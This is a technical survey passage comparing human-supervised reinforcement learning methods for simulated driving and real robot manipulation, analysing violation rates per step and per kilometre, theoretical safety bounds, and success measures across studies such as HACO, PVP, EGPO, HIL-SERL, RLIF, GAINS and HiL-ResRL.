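The supervisors, control devices and test roads varied, so the table doesn't reliably show which supervised method is best. The supervised methods differ much less from each other than from the unsupervised agent, which needed 20 to 100 times as many steps to reach a similar or slightly higher success rate. No agent matched the human drivers in the same studies, who succeeded 95% to 98% of the time.

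### Does the agent learn to drive like a nervous instructor?

Supervisors most often rescue a car by slowing it down, so an agent that learns from rescues sees a lot of braking, always marked as correct. Li and colleagues, who developed HACO, acknowledge that their agents drove slowly and kept giving way at junctions. HACO's agents had about the same success rate as the unsupervised SAC agents but a lower average return (349 against 387), which includes a bonus for speed. The SAC agents' return was even higher than the human expert's 358. These averages vary a lot between runs, but they are consistent with HACO's agents driving slowly.

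A method without rewards discourages slow driving only if the supervisor treats it as a mistake. In the PVP experiments, Peng and colleagues told people to intervene whenever the agent drove in a way they would not, which includes driving too slowly as well as driving dangerously. This may help, but it requires more interventions from someone who is already watching constantly.

The evidence is mixed on whether adding a reward for progress and speed helps. EGPO's agent had a reward for moving forward and averaged 27.5 km/h, while a behaviour-cloned agent averaged 15 km/h. However, EGPO's supervisor was a program, which may not brake as readily as a worried person. When Peng and colleagues added the simulator's reward to PVP, success fell from 86% to 76% in a single run, and the average return fell too.

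A cautious car can also disrupt traffic. If it brakes suddenly, the car behind it has to brake too, and the disturbance travels back through the traffic. In *Human as AI Mentor*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) place a line of simulated human-driven cars behind the learning vehicle and penalize the agent for disturbing them and for needing a takeover. They report smoother traffic and safer driving than with earlier methods. The penalty for disturbing traffic discourages sudden braking, but a car crawling at a constant speed would incur little of it once the cars behind had slowed down.

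## Does supervision make training safer per step, or only shorter?

HACO's agent caused 30 violations while it learned to drive in MetaDrive, and an unsupervised SAC agent with a penalty for crashes caused 2,768. Both agents ended up succeeding in just over 80% of test drives. Li and colleagues describe HACO as two orders of magnitude safer, but its agent trained for 30,000 steps and the SAC agent for a million. Per 1,000 steps, the HACO agent caused 1.0 violations and the SAC agent 2.8, a difference of less than a factor of 3, compared with about 90 for the totals.

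The total number of violations matters to a team that needs one trained car, because it measures the damage done before the policy works. Shortening training is a valid way to reduce it. The rate per step measures how well the supervisor protects the car during training, and indicates how many violations to expect if training has to run longer. If HACO's rate stayed the same for a million steps, the supervised agent would cause about 1,000 violations.

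### Seven measures of the same experiment

HACO's main experiment looks quite different depending on the measure. The numbers below are averages over three runs.

| Measure | HACO's result | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Total training violations | 30 | The length of training |
| Violation rate | 1.0 per 1,000 steps | Slow driving, or a long safe period after a dangerous start |
| Cost per episode | 0.79 (in tests) | The length of an episode, and whether a crash ends it |
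| Steps to a target success rate | 30,000 to reach 83% | The choice of target |
| Human data | 8,316 steps | Leaves out the time spent watching |
| Intervention rate | 28% | An inattentive supervisor also intervenes rarely |
| Human time | About 50 minutes | The speed of the simulator |

The length of a step varies between machines, which makes rates per step hard to compare. MetaDrive runs at ten steps a second, and the mobile robots in the PVP4Real experiments run at five. Peng and colleagues also trained PVP in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, at thirty steps a second. One violation per 1,000 steps therefore means one every 100 seconds in MetaDrive, every 200 seconds on the robots and about every 33 seconds in the game. Even HACO's rate would be alarming on a real road.

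Researchers also count different things. Li and colleagues counted collisions with vehicles and obstacles. The PVP experiments and *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which describes a related driving method, also included the pavement and added 1 for every time step of contact. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a set of algorithms for safe driving, also counts leaving the road. A car that scrapes along a barrier for one second could therefore add 1 to the total in one experiment and 10 in another.

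A sum also treats a long scrape like a series of brief touches. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps instead, averaged over episodes. Ten separate one-step touches would score 1 on this measure, and a ten-step scrape would score 10. This helps show how severe the violations are, but it would give a low score to frequent brief collisions, so it works best alongside a count of violations.

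Total violations during training remain a popular headline result. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines human overrides with automatic safety corrections. It reports 29.07 violations during MetaDrive training and 85% success in tests. The total is almost the same as HACO's, but without the number of training steps it doesn't show which car was safer per step. Episodes also end at the first collision, whereas a single drive in the HACO experiments can include several.

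### Violations per 1,000 steps

The studies of HACO, PVP, H-DSAC and EGPO all report total violations and total steps, but not the ratio between them, which is shown in the last column of this table.

| Experiment | Who drives during training | Violations | Steps | Violations per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | Agent with a human supervisor | 30 | 30,000 | 1.0 |
| HACO | SAC with a Lagrangian weight | 1,840 | 1,000,000 | 1.8 |
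| HACO | SAC with a crash penalty | 2,768 | 1,000,000 | 2.8 |
| PVP | Agent with a human supervisor | 76.8 | 40,000 | 1.9 |
| PVP | TD3 | 1,740 | 1,000,000 | 1.7 |
| PVP | Human alone | 39 | 30,000 | 1.3 |
| H-DSAC | Agent with a human supervisor | 32 | 50,000 | 0.6 |
| H-DSAC | SAC | 7,940 | 1,000,000 | 7.9 |
| H-DSAC | Human alone | 23 | 50,000 | 0.5 |
| EGPO, small trial | Agent with a human supervisor | 6 | 15,000 | 0.4 |
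| EGPO, small trial | SAC with a Lagrangian weight | 452.5 | 185,000 | 2.4 |

In every experiment, shorter training explains much of the difference in total violations. In EGPO's trial on a single map, the unsupervised agent caused 74 times as many violations as the supervised one because it trained for 12 times as long and had 6 times the violation rate. The H-DSAC experiment has the largest difference in rates, a factor of 12, but its unsupervised agent also trained for 20 times as long.

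With PVP, supervision did not lower the rate of violations. PVP averaged 1.9 violations per 1,000 steps, while TD3, the off-policy algorithm it builds on, averaged 1.7 without a supervisor. This difference means little because TD3's total varied a lot between runs. The 23-fold reduction in total violations came entirely from shorter training.

The people who supervised those PVP agents used a keyboard. When Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other devices, again for 40,000 steps, the agent caused 21 violations with a gamepad and 12 with a steering wheel, or 0.5 and 0.3 per 1,000 steps. Each figure seems to come from a single run. The device changed the violation rate by a factor of six, which is more than the difference between HACO and any version of SAC in the same study. Whether supervision lowers the rate seems to depend a good deal on how well the supervisor can steer.

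Comparisons between studies are much less reliable than comparisons within one. SAC's rate was 2.8 in the HACO experiments and 7.9 in the H-DSAC experiments, although both used the same simulator and number of steps. The H-DSAC experiments used 20 road layouts for training and the HACO experiments used 50, and the reward formulas also differed. HACO's rate of 1.0 and H-DSAC's rate of 0.6 therefore don't show that H-DSAC is safer.

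Dividing violations by steps can also mislead if the violations didn't happen during the listed steps. The HACO results list 3,700 violations and 36,000 steps for GAIL, a method that imitates demonstrations while practising in the simulator. Those 36,000 steps are the size of the demonstration set, not the amount of practice, so dividing by them gives a misleading rate of 103 violations per 1,000 steps. For their own GAIL runs, Peng and colleagues list two million practice steps and 25,900 violations, or 13 per 1,000.

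### The dangerous first steps

A defender of supervision can object that comparing HACO with the million-step average is unfair. An unsupervised agent crashes most at the start, before it has learned anything, but its average also includes hundreds of thousands of later steps in which it already drives fairly well. HACO's average covers only the first 30,000 steps, when its agent had little experience.

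Suppose the SAC agent caused 15 violations per 1,000 steps during its first 100,000 steps and 1.4 after that. Its average over a million steps would be

$$0.1 \times 15 + 0.9 \times 1.4 = 2.76$$

which is the published figure. In this made-up case, SAC would be 15 times as dangerous as HACO during the period that matters most, although its average is less than three times as high. Running an unsupervised agent for longer raises its total and lowers its average rate, so the choice of a million steps makes it look worse on one measure and better on the other.

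A fair comparison counts violations over the same early steps of supervised and unsupervised training. Peng and colleagues plotted these curves for the first 200,000 steps and report that EGPO kept violations per episode close to zero, well below the unsupervised methods. The supervisor was a program, which never gets tired or distracted, so the curves may overstate how safe training is under a human supervisor. HACO's paper also has enlarged plots of early learning, but it doesn't give the number of violations in an unsupervised agent's first 30,000 steps.

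EGPO's test results give a rough idea of how dangerous the early phase is. After about 200,000 steps, the SAC agent with a crash penalty still caused 8.68 violations per test drive. A drive lasts at most 1,500 steps, so this is at least 5.8 violations per 1,000 steps, twice the million-step average from the HACO experiments. The finished SAC agent in those experiments caused 0.73 violations per test drive. The two studies used different roads and rewards, but the size of the difference supports the objection. Supervision probably makes the early steps safer by more than the averages suggest.

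Comparing methods over an equal number of steps also gives a fairer measure of learning. In simulations for PVP4Real, Peng and colleagues gave every method 40,000 steps and repeated each run eight times. The supervisor was a fairly poor driving program that succeeded in about 80% of drives and crashed in about 10%. Agents trained with this supervisor made good progress, while unsupervised agents learned hardly anything useful. Stopping unsupervised training at 40,000 steps would therefore reduce its total violations but produce a car that couldn't drive.

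Safety researchers outside driving have sometimes measured the early phase more directly. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots with a network designed to estimate safety cautiously. They derived a limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure at every training iteration and compared failure rates during training as well as final performance. A study of human supervision could do the same by reporting violations for each block of, say, 5,000 steps.

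### Crashes per kilometre

A car can lower its violation rate per step by driving slowly. If two cars each crash once per kilometre, one at 15 km/h and the other at 27.5 km/h, the slower car takes 1.8 times as many steps to cover the same distance. Its rate per step is therefore 45% lower, although it is no safer per kilometre. The slower car also hits things with less force, which neither rate measures.

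This matters for HACO because its agents learned to drive slowly. If they covered half as much ground per step during training as the unsupervised agents, HACO's rate of 1.0 would be equivalent to 2.0 at the unsupervised agents' speed. That would still be below the 2.8 for SAC with a crash penalty, but slightly above the 1.8 for SAC with a Lagrangian weight. The HACO results don't include the distance driven in training, so the correction can't be calculated from them.

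The distance driven in EGPO's tests can be estimated from the reward. The agent earned one point per metre of progress and 20 for arriving, so the average return minus the arrival bonus is roughly the distance in metres. EGPO's agent covered about 371 metres per drive with 0.56 violations, or 1.5 per kilometre. SAC with a Lagrangian weight covered about 321 metres with 2.21 violations, or 6.9 per kilometre. The supervised agent's advantage in these tests therefore did not come only from slow driving.

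The slow behaviour-cloned agent in that study had about 0.4 violations per kilometre, so it was safer than EGPO's agent even after correcting for distance. But it often failed to arrive, and a car that doesn't finish a route can miss its difficult parts. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* accounts for this by checking success first, then violations and distance, and finally speed and the number of vehicles overtaken. The same checks would be useful for training runs.

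### The supervisor's own mistakes

Even an excellent supervisor crashes occasionally, which sets a practical lower limit on the violation rate. In the PVP study, a person driving alone caused 1.3 violations per 1,000 steps, and training with a supervisor caused 1.9. In the H-DSAC study, the rates were 0.5 and 0.6. Based on the unrounded rates, supervised training caused about 40% to 50% more violations per step than human driving in both studies.

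Peng and colleagues' analysis of PVP separates the supervisor's two kinds of mistake. If κ is the probability that the agent does something bad at a given step and the person fails to stop it, ε is the probability that the person's own action is bad, and ψ is the intervention rate, then

$$\text{violation rate} \le \kappa + \epsilon\,\psi$$

The PVP supervisors drove for 37% of the steps. If they crashed as often during takeovers as when driving alone, their own driving would have caused about 0.37 × 1.3 = 0.5 violations per 1,000 steps. The other 1.4 would have come from agent mistakes that nobody stopped. The same calculation for H-DSAC gives 0.1 from the person's driving and 0.5 from the agent's mistakes. About three quarters of the violations in both studies would then come from mistakes that the supervisor stopped too late or not at all. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because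 a takeover often begins with the car already in trouble, which makes it harder than ordinary driving.

The formula also shows why the rate can fall below the floor. If a supervisor caught every mistake, κ would be 0 and the rate would be at most εψ, which is lower than the supervisor's own rate whenever the agent drives part of the time. This may explain why violations during EGPO's training fell below those of the supervising program driving alone. Another possible explanation is that the agent had become safer than its supervisor.

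EGPO comes with its own mathematical guarantee, which is much weaker than its results:

$$\hat V \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,K'_\eta\right)$$

Here V̂ is the expected number of unsafe steps, with later steps discounted by γ. The supervisor's probability of an unsafe action is at most ε in any state. As before, η is EGPO's threshold for overriding an action, and K′ is the size of the largest set of actions that the supervisor allows in any state. With ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K′ = 1, the bound is

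$$\frac{0.001}{0.01}\,(1 + 20 + 99) = 12$$

The corresponding limit for the supervisor alone is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The discounted total would be 100 if every step were unsafe, so a value of 12 is equivalent to 120 unsafe steps per 1,000. The guarantee therefore permits about 50 times the violation rate of the unsupervised agent in EGPO's human trial.

Most of the looseness comes from the 99, because the proof counts the failures the supervisor might have after the agent's action without subtracting those the supervisor would have risked anyway. The two would largely cancel. The 20 covers unsafe actions that the supervisor allows because its own policy might also have chosen them. Raising η lowers the bound but hinders learning.

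The bound for HACO has a similar problem and an apparent error. Its published form has ε² in the last term, where the preceding line of the proof has ε. With the same values and κ = 0.001, the published form gives 0.21, but the version with ε gives 10.1. PVP's formula gives only 0.14 at an intervention rate of 37%, because it assumes a limit on missed interventions instead of trying to derive one. Anyone who wants to use it has to measure how often a real supervisor misses a needed intervention.

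Experiments with weaker supervisors support the idea that a better supervisor makes training safer. When Peng and colleagues used less skilled driving programs as supervisors in EGPO, the agents turned out worse and training involved more violations. The researchers suspect that a half-trained supervisor intervenes erratically and confuses the agent.

A mediocre supervisor can still be better than none. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) tested a method that uses estimated values to decide when a supervising program should step in. Training was safer and more efficient than with ordinary reinforcement learning, whether the supervisor's quality was high, medium or low. The supervisors were all programs, so the result may not apply to a tired person.

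### HACO's results in a second laboratory

When Peng and colleagues compared HACO with PVP, HACO's success rate was 14% with a keyboard, 36% with a steering wheel and 0% with a gamepad, down from 83% in the original study, despite 10,000 extra training steps. The original supervisors had used a steering wheel, so the control device can explain only part of the difference.

The later version of HACO also learned from batches of 128 steps instead of 1,024, with a learning rate three times as high and a tenth of the weight on the part of the loss that favours the human's actions. Such changes can easily determine whether an algorithm works, so the later results don't show how HACO would have done with its original settings.

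Each of the original experiments had one human supervisor, and the main result averages three runs. The later HACO results have no measure of variation and seem to come from one run per device. In the original study, long, infrequent takeovers cut success to 40%, so a different style of supervision could explain a result like the 36% with a steering wheel, even if neither study contains an error.

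HACO's training safety held up better than its success rate. With a steering wheel, its agent caused 42 violations in 40,000 steps, or 1.05 per 1,000, almost exactly the original rate. But the supervisor had to drive for 53% of the steps, compared with 28% in the original experiments. The car stayed about as safe because the supervisor drove much more, and the agent learned less.

Success on "new" roads in MetaDrive can be misleading because those roads may have appeared in training. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) found that the simulator chooses a road by taking the remainder when the seed is divided by the number of available roads. With the default of 100 roads, test seeds 10,000 to 10,019 lead to roads 0 to 19, which were in the training set. Correcting the setting revealed a safety difference between two methods that had looked equally safe. There is no evidence that this error affected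 HACO or PVP, but it is easy to make and hard to notice from a table of results.

PVP's success rate was nearly the same when a second laboratory trained it, but its violation rate during training roughly doubled. When supervisors used a steering wheel, the agent succeeded in 81% of test drives in the original study and 80% in the H-DSAC study, which trained it three times on its own set of roads. The violation rates were 0.3 and 0.7 per 1,000 steps.

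## How are robot arms and humanoids trained on real hardware with a person watching?

A robot arm on a workbench is less dangerous than a car, but it can bend the pins of a circuit board, knock things over or strain its own joints. It also needs the scene reset between attempts, which a person or a scripted motion may have to do hundreds of times in a session. A car can drive on from one stretch of road to the next, but an arm that has inserted a memory card needs the card removed from its slot before it can try again.

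Researchers who train robots on real hardware with a person watching usually start from HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning). Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, which they later published in *Science Robotics*. Researchers proposing newer methods often reuse parts of HIL-SERL and compare their results with it.

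### A session with a memory card

Suppose the arm has to learn to push a memory card into a motherboard, using two cameras on its wrist. The operator first steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that controls movement and rotation in three dimensions, and typically collects 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure in about five minutes. A classifier trained on these examples detects success and supplies the reward, which is 1 when the card is in the slot and 0 otherwise.

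The detector has to be accurate, because an agent can earn reward without doing the task if it finds a position that the detector wrongly classifies as success. In the memory-card task, the detector was 97% accurate. When a detector makes mistakes, the researchers collect more examples of the confusing cases.

Next, the operator demonstrates the task 20 times before training starts. The policy makes ten decisions a second, and each attempt lasts at most ten seconds. After each attempt, a scripted motion moves the arm to a new starting position within a range of a few centimetres. In other tasks, such as fitting a belt over pulleys, a person resets the parts by hand.

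The operator watches throughout and can take over with the SpaceMouse at any time. They take over often at first and less often as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

The memory-card policy needed 32,000 steps, or about 53 minutes of control at ten steps a second. The whole session took 1.5 hours, including resets, planned stops and computation.

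### Which layer prevents which harm

A person can't react quickly enough to stop an arm from pressing too hard, so that job belongs to the low-level controller. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, describe the controller design that HIL-SERL uses for contact tasks. The policy chooses a target position ten times a second, and the controller pulls the arm towards it 1,000 times a second, like a damped spring. A distant target would stretch the spring and produce a large force, so the controller limits the gap between the arm and its target to a small distance Δ. The force from the spring and damper is then at most

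$$k_p\,\Delta + 2\,k_d\,\Delta\,f$$

where k_p is the stiffness, k_d is the damping and f is the controller's frequency. The second term covers the worst case, in which the gap flips from one extreme to the other within a single update.

For example, suppose the stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre and the policy sets a target 5 centimetres below the tabletop. Without the limit, the arm would press on the table with 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object. With Δ at 1 millimetre, it would press with 2 newtons. The arm can still move quickly through empty space, because the controller updates the target 100 times per decision, moving it up to 10 centimetres in total.

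Limiting the policy's own actions can be impractical, because a circuit board may tolerate so little force that each action would have to be a few micrometres long, and the arm would take far too many steps to reach the board.

This limit doesn't prevent every accident. A fast-moving arm still has momentum when it hits something, and a light push in the wrong place can knock an object over. Real setups therefore combine several safeguards.

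| Layer | What it prevents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant controller with a limited gap | Crushing or bending parts by pressing hard | Mistakes that need little force |
| Workspace and speed limits | Moving outside the task area or too fast | Mistakes inside the area at normal speed |
| Automatic stop at joint or force limits | Further strain on the arm | The contact that triggered the stop |
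| Small learned corrections to an existing policy | Large random movements | Mistakes the existing policy already makes |
| Human operator | Deadlocks and hazards that need judgement | Anything faster than human reactions |

The success detector isn't in the table because it protects the learning process, not the hardware.

### How HIL-SERL learns from corrections

HIL-SERL keeps two replay buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with the 20 or 30 demonstrations, and only corrections are added to it during training. The other buffer stores everything the robot does during training, including the corrections. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer.

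In the memory-card task, 20 demonstrations contain at most 2,000 steps. With uniform sampling, they would make up at most 6% of the data by the end of training. Equal sampling instead draws half of every batch from human data, as PVP does.

Whereas PVP labels the human's actions as good, HIL-SERL learns their value from the task reward, so its policy can abandon a human habit that turns out to be slow. The discount factor favors faster success. In the memory-card task, the imitation policy takes 83 steps on average and the HIL-SERL policy takes 48. With γ = 0.97, success after 83 steps has a value of 0.97⁸³ ≈ 0.08 at the start, while success after 48 steps has a value of about 0.23, almost three times as much.

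The imitation policy in this comparison was trained with HG-DAgger, in which a person takes over when the robot goes wrong and the policy learns to copy the corrections. Luo and colleagues trained it on the same number of episodes as HIL-SERL and aimed for a similar number of corrections. They tested each policy 100 times.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success: imitation | Success: HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt: imitation | Seconds per attempt: HIL-SERL |
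|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Clip a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

Across all tasks, imitation averaged a 49.7% success rate. A policy that succeeds in all 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, which would matter on a production line. The researchers didn't test the policies in unstructured environments.

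Corrections were essential for some tasks but not for others. Luo and colleagues trained a version of HIL-SERL with 200 demonstrations and no corrections. It succeeded in 48% of memory-card trials, never fitted the dashboard panel, and flipped an object in a pan every time. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, HIL-SERL failed at all three tasks. The earlier SERL system learned to insert a circuit-board component in 20 minutes without corrections.

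Luo and colleagues warn human supervisors against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because this inflates the value estimates and makes training unstable. The cause is probably the same as in driving, where an agent's mistake can get credit for the human's correction that follows.

There is little evidence about damage during training. Luo and colleagues say that training didn't damage the motherboard's delicate parts, and the motherboard booted after the finished policies assembled it. But they measured success, speed and intervention rate, and didn't count drops, jams or hard contacts.

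Other laboratories have had less success with HIL-SERL on their own tasks. *UniIntervene++* reports an average success rate of 84% for it over five tasks, with an intervention rate of 54%.

### A bad demonstrator can be a good judge

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue for learning from a person's decision to intervene instead of from the correction. They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. This prevents the crash but doesn't demonstrate good driving, and the car should learn to avoid the situation instead. Their method gives a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. It needs no task reward, and the corrections don't have to be optimal.

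Everything then depends on when the supervisor steps in. In simulation, the researchers used a program that judges actions by one set of values, Q_ref, and acts by a separate and possibly much worse policy:

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q_{\text{ref}}(s, a_{\text{expert}}) > Q_{\text{ref}}(s, a_{\text{agent}}) + \delta \\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

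With β at 0.95, the program misses 5% of the actions it considers clearly worse than its own and interrupts 5% of the rest.

One program used as a supervisor scored about 20 out of 100 when it controlled a two-legged walker itself. Under its supervision, RLIF reached 103 and HG-DAgger reached 12. RLIF scored 19 when the interventions came at random times, so most of the useful information was in when the supervisor intervened. Performance also fell when the researchers made the supervisor's judgement worse.

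RLIF also comes with a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

$$V^* - V_{\text{RLIF}} \le \min\big(V^* - V_{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V_{\text{expert}}\big) + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

V* is the value of the best policy, V_ref that of the policy behind the supervisor's judgement, and V_expert that of the supervisor's own actions. The error ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the latter two policies. The corresponding bound for DAgger-style imitation has V* − V_expert in place of the minimum. If the best policy is worth 100, the judgement 90 and the supervisor's actions 20, and the last term of each bound is 5, RLIF can fall short of the best policy by at most 15 and imitation by at most 85. The result assumes that the supervisor intervenes according to the rule above.

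On a real arm with a human operator, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, reaching 100% success in 20 minutes, including resets and computation. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. Luo and colleagues leave the safety of this kind of exploration to future work.

An agent trained only to avoid interventions may neglect the task. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested RLIF on opening a simulated cabinet. It did well for about 3,000 steps, then deteriorated quickly. They attribute the decline to the lack of a reward for reaching the goal. HACO's agent had a similar problem when interventions carried a fixed penalty.

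### When the timing is unreliable

Zhang and colleagues also measured how consistently people decide when to intervene. Two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. At ten decisions a second, a delay of a third of a second would put RLIF's penalty about three steps late.

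GAINS (August 2026) has the robot explore cautiously instead of trying to correct the timing. Its critic predicts a range of possible returns for each action. The robot samples several actions from its policy, averages the lower part of each action's predicted returns, and carries out the action with the highest average.

Suppose one action has four equally likely returns of −1, −1, 9 and 9, and another has 2, 3, 3 and 4. The first has the higher average, at 4 against 3, but the robot chooses the second because the lower half of its returns averages 2.5, compared with −1 for the first.

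The agent receives +10 for success and −1 for a safety violation or for the step before an intervention. A violation occurs when the robot leaves the workspace, exceeds a speed limit or collides with itself, and it ends the episode. Zhang and colleagues used this definition only in simulation because they considered violations unacceptable on a real robot.

On a simulated task of pushing boxes into place, GAINS reached 94% success, and its final policy had no violations. Without cautious exploration, success fell by 13.4% and training involved 28 more violations on average. Unusually, people decided when to intervene, but a trained program supplied the corrections. For this task, the researchers had trained that program with GAINS. All the methods received the program's help, but it might have suited GAINS best.

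Another test shows why a low violation count isn't enough. When the researchers replaced part of the training loss with a more standard version, the robot committed fewer violations because it made little progress, and success fell by 30.7%.

On real arms, GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug, with over 90% success after 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly on the plug, probably because the operator's view was partly blocked and the operator intervened late.

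### Corrections as preferences

A reward for success alone can encourage unsafe shortcuts. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka arm to press a bell. The arm should approach from above because a push from the side can tip the bell over. Without information about the operator's preferences, the policy prioritized quick contact and often moved sideways near the bell.

OHP-RL, from May 2026, treats each correction as a comparison. The operator preferred action a_p to the robot's proposal a_w, but a_p needn't be the best action available. Alongside ordinary learning from the task reward, the policy minimises

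$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a - a_p\rVert - \lVert a - a_w\rVert\big)$$

which moves its current action a towards the operator's choice and away from the rejected one. A learned gate, β(s), sets the strength of this pull in each state. In states with corrections, its target is

$$\sigma\big(Q(s,a_p) - Q(s,\tilde a)\big)$$

where ã is an action from the current policy and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the operator's action is worth 0.9 and the policy's 0.4, the target is 0.62. If the policy later does better than the operator by the same margin, the target falls to 0.38. Elsewhere, training pushes the gate towards zero, so that the operator's preferences don't spread to situations where nobody expressed any.

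The gate's average value was close to 0.5, but fixing it at 0.5 cut success at the bell from 100% to 76%. The learned gate was strongest near the bell, where a sideways approach was most likely to go wrong.

Mo and colleagues compared OHP-RL with several other methods, including two developed for driving, on three real tasks. The numbers are success rates without human help.

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
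|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

HACO's poor results suggest that an arm with a precise goal needs the task reward that HACO leaves out. SiLRI, which adds imitation of human corrections to reinforcement learning, almost matched OHP-RL on the sandbag task.

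The researchers then changed how the operator corrected the robot in the sandbag task. The operator now only moved it away from danger, without guiding it back towards a good path. The success rate fell from 66% to 30% with SiLRI and from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL. Corrections that only keep a robot safe may therefore teach it less than corrections that also advance the task.

### Ending an attempt before the robot gets hurt

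The system in *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator declare an attempt a failure when it can't be corrected, such as when a plug is jammed at an angle. Declaring a failure resets the robot. The arm also stops automatically when it reaches a joint limit or meets too much force.

HiL-ResRL, from June 2026, starts with a policy that has already learned from demonstrations and leaves it unchanged. A small additional policy learns to adjust its actions:

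$$a = a_{\text{base}} + \lambda\, a_{\text{residual}}$$

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, limits the residual, which is the adjustment to the existing policy's action, so exploration stays close to behaviour that already works fairly well. When the operator steps in, their input replaces the residual, so they adjust the existing policy's action instead of controlling the arm alone. The operator also judges success, because the gripper can hide a half-inserted plug from the cameras.

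The original policies succeeded in 50% to 80% of attempts on three industrial tasks. After 40 to 90 minutes of training, the success rate was above 90%.

Liu and colleagues also counted automatic emergency stops while a real UR5e arm learned to insert a multi-pin plug. The arm made 15 emergency stops in one hour without a human and 2 with one. Both versions trained for the same time, so shorter training can't explain this difference, though it explained much of the difference in the driving experiments. The version with a human also had a higher success rate.

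This is the clearest evidence from a real arm that supervision can improve both safety and learning, but it covers only one task and apparently one run of each version. The count also leaves out attempts that the operator ended early, so operator resets may have replaced some of the missing stops. Resets presumably strain the hardware less, but they still interrupt training.

### Taking over a humanoid

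Taking control of a humanoid is harder than correcting a robot arm, because the operator has to match the robot's whole body. *ROVE* (June 2026), from XPENG Robotics and several universities, describes the procedure for a humanoid with dexterous hands. When a supervisor sees a failure coming, the robot pauses. A second person, using a motion-capture system and a virtual-reality headset, copies the robot's pose as closely as possible and then takes over. A filter smooths the first commands so that the joints don't jerk.

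Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back when they take over and adapt to the robot's position. ROVE therefore divides each recording into the robot's attempt, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. It places a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation, so the operator's fumbling doesn't count as part of a good recovery. In one comparison on a whiteboard-erasing task, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced success from 65% to 50%.

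The value function also gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. Suppose half the recordings from some awkward position end in a recovery worth −50 and half in a failure worth −500, for an average of −275. If outcomes above the estimate count nine times as much as those below it, the estimate rises to −95, which is closer to what a competent recovery would achieve. The policy then learns to favour actions that lead to better-than-usual results.

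Over three rounds of data collection and training, successes rose from 9 to 16 out of 20 (45% to 80%) at erasing a whiteboard and from 17 to 26 out of 30 (56.7% to 86.7%) at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied all of the operator's actions, did worse than the original policy on both tasks. The humanoid's policy changes only between rounds, so operators don't have to supervise it while it is changing.

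### Few studies count accidents

Papers on supervised manipulation nearly always report success and often report speed or the intervention rate. They report safety events during training much less often. *SEVI*, by Shithil and Liu, counted unsafe events on a real arm, but a learned critic did the intercepting, not a person.

| Study | Main measures on real robots | Safety events counted during training |
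|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Success, task time, intervention rate | None |
| RLIF | Success, training time | None |
| OHP-RL | Success, task time, intervention rate | None |
| ROVE | Success | None |
| GAINS | Success, episode length | Workspace, speed and self-collision violations, in simulation only |
| HiL-ResRL | Success, training time | Automatic emergency stops, on one real task |

The pattern continues in newer work. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a September paper with five tasks on a real UR5e, evaluates success, human intervention and efficiency.

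The violation count in GAINS and the emergency-stop count in HiL-ResRL aren't comparable. A robot that leaves its workspace without touching anything would commit a violation in GAINS but might not trigger a stop in HiL-ResRL. A robot that jams a plug inside its workspace could trigger a stop without committing a violation. A laboratory could also reduce its count of emergency stops by raising the force limit.

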